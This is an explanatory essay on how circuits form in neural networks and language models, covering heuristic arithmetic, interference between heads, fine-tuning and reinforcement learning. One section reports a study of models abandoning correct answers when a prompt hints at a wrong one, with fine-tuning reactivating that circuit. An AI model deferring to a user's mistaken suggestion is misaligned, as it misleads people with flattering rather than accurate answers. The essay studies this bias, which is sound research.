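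Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks in equal proportions, 27 learned the combined task within two billion examples. None of the 40 trained on the combined task alone did, even though it made up only a fifth of the mixed data. Collecting more examples of the combined task alone would therefore have been the wrong way to teach it.

Those networks had two hidden layers, so the first could solve the simple tasks and the second could combine the answers. Of 40 networks with only one hidden layer, 19 learned the combined task, and they learned it much more slowly. Broad training also helped the networks with one hidden layer, so combining earlier answers in a later layer can't be the whole explanation.

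Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived, and note that developers can train good narrow systems in many areas, such as self-driving cars, without a broad collection of text. Some practitioners go further and say transformers will learn almost any data from the start, however hard it looks to people, and that putting easy material first usually hurts. Their claim doesn't directly contradict the experiment, which mixed easy and hard tasks throughout training. But nobody has shown that an important ability of a large language model depends this strongly on including simpler material in training.

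### Shortcuts that work well enough

Suppose a network has learned rough rules that give the right answer on 95 per cent of the examples where an exact method applies. The exact method then improves predictions on only the other 5 per cent. In the earlier example, this would raise the data needed to learn the exact method from one trillion tokens to 20 trillion. If a larger network learned better rules that covered 99 per cent of cases, it would need 100 trillion. Scale can therefore make a network less likely to develop an exact method, because it also improves the rough rules.

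Language models seem to do arithmetic mostly by rough rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps. In Llama3-8B, they found a circuit that accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on such prompts. MLP blocks in the second half of the network produced the answers, and only about 200 neurons in each block mattered for any one operation.

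The researchers could assign 91 per cent of the important neurons to simple rules. One neuron was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of numbers in that range. Some responded when one of the operands was even.

No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. As a simplified example, suppose a model is computing 226 − 68. One neuron slightly raises the logits of numbers from 150 to 180, another does the same for numbers ending in 8, and a third for numbers that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. Only the right answer, 158, gets all three increases, which together put its logit ahead of the others.

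To test whether the model used the rules, Nikankin and colleagues disabled the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems.

On average, more of the model's rule neurons applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker. The mistakes therefore did not come from having too few rules, and adding more neurons of the same kind might not fix them.

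Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through training. They found the rules at the earliest point where the model was good at arithmetic, and no sign that it had used another method earlier or later. That fits the idea that early shortcuts leave little reason to learn an exact method, but it doesn't show that an exact method would have formed without them. They warn that their models treat a number such as 226 as a single token, and that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

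The training data can also lead a network to take a shortcut. In experiments by Minniti and colleagues, networks learned the lower tasks in a hierarchy directly once those tasks were common enough. The loss then followed the curve expected if the network had learned each task separately. So adding examples of a hard task can make a network less likely to solve it by combining reusable parts.

### When a model has the circuit but still fails

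A wrong answer doesn't always mean a circuit is missing. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied a simple coding task in seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Given a line such as `print(str(str(str(437`, the model has to close all four open parentheses. Every model could close one or two, but none of the GPT-2 models ever closed four correctly.

The researchers looked at what individual attention heads and neurons contributed to the final logits. Most raised the logit of the right answer only for a certain number of parentheses and added noise for other numbers, but a few were more reliable. One head in CodeLlama-7b raised it almost every time, but the full model averaged 96 per cent accuracy because other components sometimes outweighed that head.

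Suppose one reliable head adds 3 to the logit of the right answer, while ten unreliable heads each add 0.5 to the logit of the same wrong answer. The wrong answer gets 5 in total and the right answer gets 3, so the model favors the wrong one. Doubling the reliable head's output gives the right answer 6, which is enough to reverse the result.

Rai and colleagues did something similar in the real models, multiplying the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor of 1.1 to 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy on three and four parentheses from zero to about 100 per cent. Strengthening 20 heads in each of three larger models did little or no harm to their general coding ability. The gains on arithmetic were smaller. Pythia-6.9B's accuracy at multiplication rose from 14 to 35 per cent, but GPT-2 XL still could not add.

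The prompts all followed the same few templates, which the researchers say may have exaggerated how well the method works. The models are also old and small by current standards. Still, the result suggests that a model that seems to lack an ability may already have a circuit for it. If a larger model starts closing its parentheses, we can't tell from test scores whether it has learned a new circuit or an existing one has become strong enough to override competing ones.

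In 2023, Ian McKenzie and colleagues described 11 tasks on which larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. In one, the model had to end a famous quotation with an unexpected word, and larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending. But when Jason Wei and other researchers at Google tested PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters, performance kept falling on only four of the 11 tasks. On six, it fell and then rose. Wei's team suggested that medium-sized models were good enough to do an easier, distracting task, and that larger ones could ignore it. Inverse scaling over a limited range of sizes is therefore not good evidence that scale will never help.

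Some stronger models still take shortcuts. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) used sentences with several nested clauses to test models that write out their reasoning. In one sentence, the grammar required that a bicycle "orbited" something, but Gemini chose "cycled around", writing in its reasoning that this made more sense. On another implausible sentence, Gemini refused to answer, while Claude and DeepSeek worked out the structure and answered correctly. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so it isn't clear whether the same internal shortcut caused both of Gemini's failures.

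### Are language models mostly shallow circuits?

In an online discussion of AI safety, one writer argued that language models are little more than huge collections of shallow circuits. A transformer can do only as many sequential steps per token as it has layers, and the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 126. A wider network can hold more circuits, but each would still be short. The writer thought this explained why models often try one strategy after another instead of using the details of a failure to plan a better one, and expected progress to level off without a change of method.

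One reply was that short steps can add up to something quite different. A model that writes out its reasoning can do another hundred or so steps for every token. People also rely heavily on rough rules and can still reason. The original writer acknowledged that long written reasoning might make the argument moot.

Others disagreed with the writer about how much information one step can pass to the next. The writer had treated each written token as a bottleneck of only about ten bits. But attention heads can also use the internal results of earlier positions, as induction heads do, and these contain far more information than the tokens. Another commenter thought the writer had overestimated how many circuits fit in a network. Superposition lets many features share neurons, but each circuit also needs weights to do its computation. This commenter expected circuits to be even shorter, and to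 work by triggering one another.

Shallow circuits can also be exact. For example, a network with only one layer learned the Clock algorithm, an exact method for modular addition. But the number of layers does limit how many dependent steps a model can do before it answers, so making the network wider won't remove that limit, though letting the model write out its steps can, without adding parameters.

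### Does fine-tuning build new circuits?

Language models first learn to predict text in a long stage called pretraining. Developers then usually fine-tune them on a much smaller set of chosen examples. If circuits take many examples to form, fine-tuning should mostly strengthen circuits that the model already has.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, using a task where the model reads which objects are in seven boxes and then has to name the object in one of them. They compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Two of these were fine-tuned only on arithmetic, yet were much better at the box task. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in the original model and ran only those heads in each version.

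| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of the 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with small added matrices | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, changing all weights | 82% | 72% |

In every version, the heads kept track of the position of the right object. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improved the existing mechanism rather than replacing it. The original heads account for 88 or 89 per cent of the arithmetic models' accuracy, but less than half of their improvement. In Goat-7B, they raise accuracy by 7 percentage points over the original model, while the full model improves by 16. When the researchers searched for circuits in the arithmetic models from scratch, they found 175 heads, including most of the original 72. So fine-tuning seems to have brought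 more heads into the circuit as well as improving the old ones.

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) puts more emphasis on change, reporting that fine-tuning adds and removes connections, mostly in the middle layers. It describes the result as a new circuit. But it counts a connection as part of the circuit only if its estimated importance is in the top 5 per cent. A connection that moves from just below that threshold to just above it would count as new, even though the model already had it. The disagreement between the two papers may therefore be more about terminology than about what fine-tuning does.

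### Switching on an existing circuit

A very small amount of fine-tuning can sometimes produce a behaviour that looks new. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied why models abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for instance with "I think the answer is B." In three models, resetting the outputs of eight attention heads to what they were without the hint reversed 69 to 92 per cent of these changes. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8 per cent.

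Most of the models followed hints even before they were trained as assistants when the question was in plain text, though many people blame this behaviour on that training. When the question was formatted as a chat, the models at that stage rarely answered correctly even without a hint, so they had few correct answers to abandon.

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, on about 200 ordinary assistant examples with no misleading hints. In the chat format, it then followed hints at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting the eight heads found in another version of the model reversed 54 to 73 per cent of its changed answers. The fine-tuning seems to have made an existing circuit for following hints work in a new format, since so few examples, none with hints, could hardly have taught the model a new one.

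This is a bias, but the same thing could happen with a useful ability. A model might fail a test because the format is unfamiliar, then pass after a little fine-tuning. Someone who compared only the scores would conclude that fine-tuning had taught the model the skill.

### What does reinforcement learning add?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, making the high-scoring ones more likely. If the model never produces a good answer, there is nothing to reinforce. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) finds that success depends on whether the original model is already likely enough to produce the desired behaviour.

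A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at each problem, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)^8

If q is 10 per cent, this is 57 per cent, so most problems provide something to learn from. If q is 0.01 per cent, it's 0.08 per cent, or fewer than one problem in a thousand. Reinforcement learning therefore has its own frequency condition, which depends on how often the model succeeds rather than how often the text uses a skill.

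In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) examined what a model does with such successes. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model arithmetic problems in a number system with scrambled labels. In some problems, the model had to apply a series of operations to a number, which suits working forwards. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number, which suits working backwards.

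The researchers fine-tuned separate versions of the model on examples solved by working forwards, backwards, or a random mixture of the two. All three reached about 80 per cent accuracy on problems with two to five steps. They then trained each version with reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps. The forwards-only version levelled off at about 60 per cent and the backwards-only version at about 50 per cent. The mixed version rose above 95 per cent, mainly because it learned which method to use for each kind of problem.

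Reinforcement learning also made the model more accurate within a method, but the researchers saw no new methods appear. They conclude that the skills a model has before this training limit what it can gain. They tested one small model on one artificial task for at most 1,000 training steps, and they classified its written solutions instead of tracing circuits.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) explains that it is still disputed whether this holds more generally. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning often makes a model more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts without expanding the range of problems it can solve in many attempts. For example, a model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts has a 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 500. Training could make it succeed on the first attempt without giving it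 any new ability in this sense. Others have reported that training for longer, or on tasks that require combining skills, can lead to solutions that the original model did not find even in many attempts.

The circuits view could be consistent with either result. A model that already has the parts of a solution might first combine them during reinforcement learning, provided it gets some reward along the way. To call this a new circuit, researchers would have to show that the connections between the parts were absent before that training, and a low success rate isn't enough evidence.

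Gupta and colleagues come closest to tracing such a change inside language models. They compared versions from just before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Hints had a stronger effect afterwards in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two models, they then swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the two versions. For hints that suggested an answer, this moved each version 61 to 73 per cent of the way towards the other's behaviour. Much of the change was therefore in those layers' attention patterns, which fits the idea that the training adjusted an existing circuit. In a model with 70 billion parameters, the effect of hints did not change, but reinforcement learning had barely altered its weights.

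### More ability from less compute

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally less capable model. GPT-5's greater ability would be surprising if ability depended only on the number of circuits, and that number depended only on the scale of training.

This is less surprising if a model can improve in other ways. Its developers might have used data richer in the skills they wanted, trained it to choose better among methods it already had, or let it write out more steps before answering. The estimate doesn't show how much each contributed. But a scaling law fitted to pretraining runs on a fixed kind of text leaves them all out, so it can't predict which of two models will have a particular ability when their developers trained them differently.
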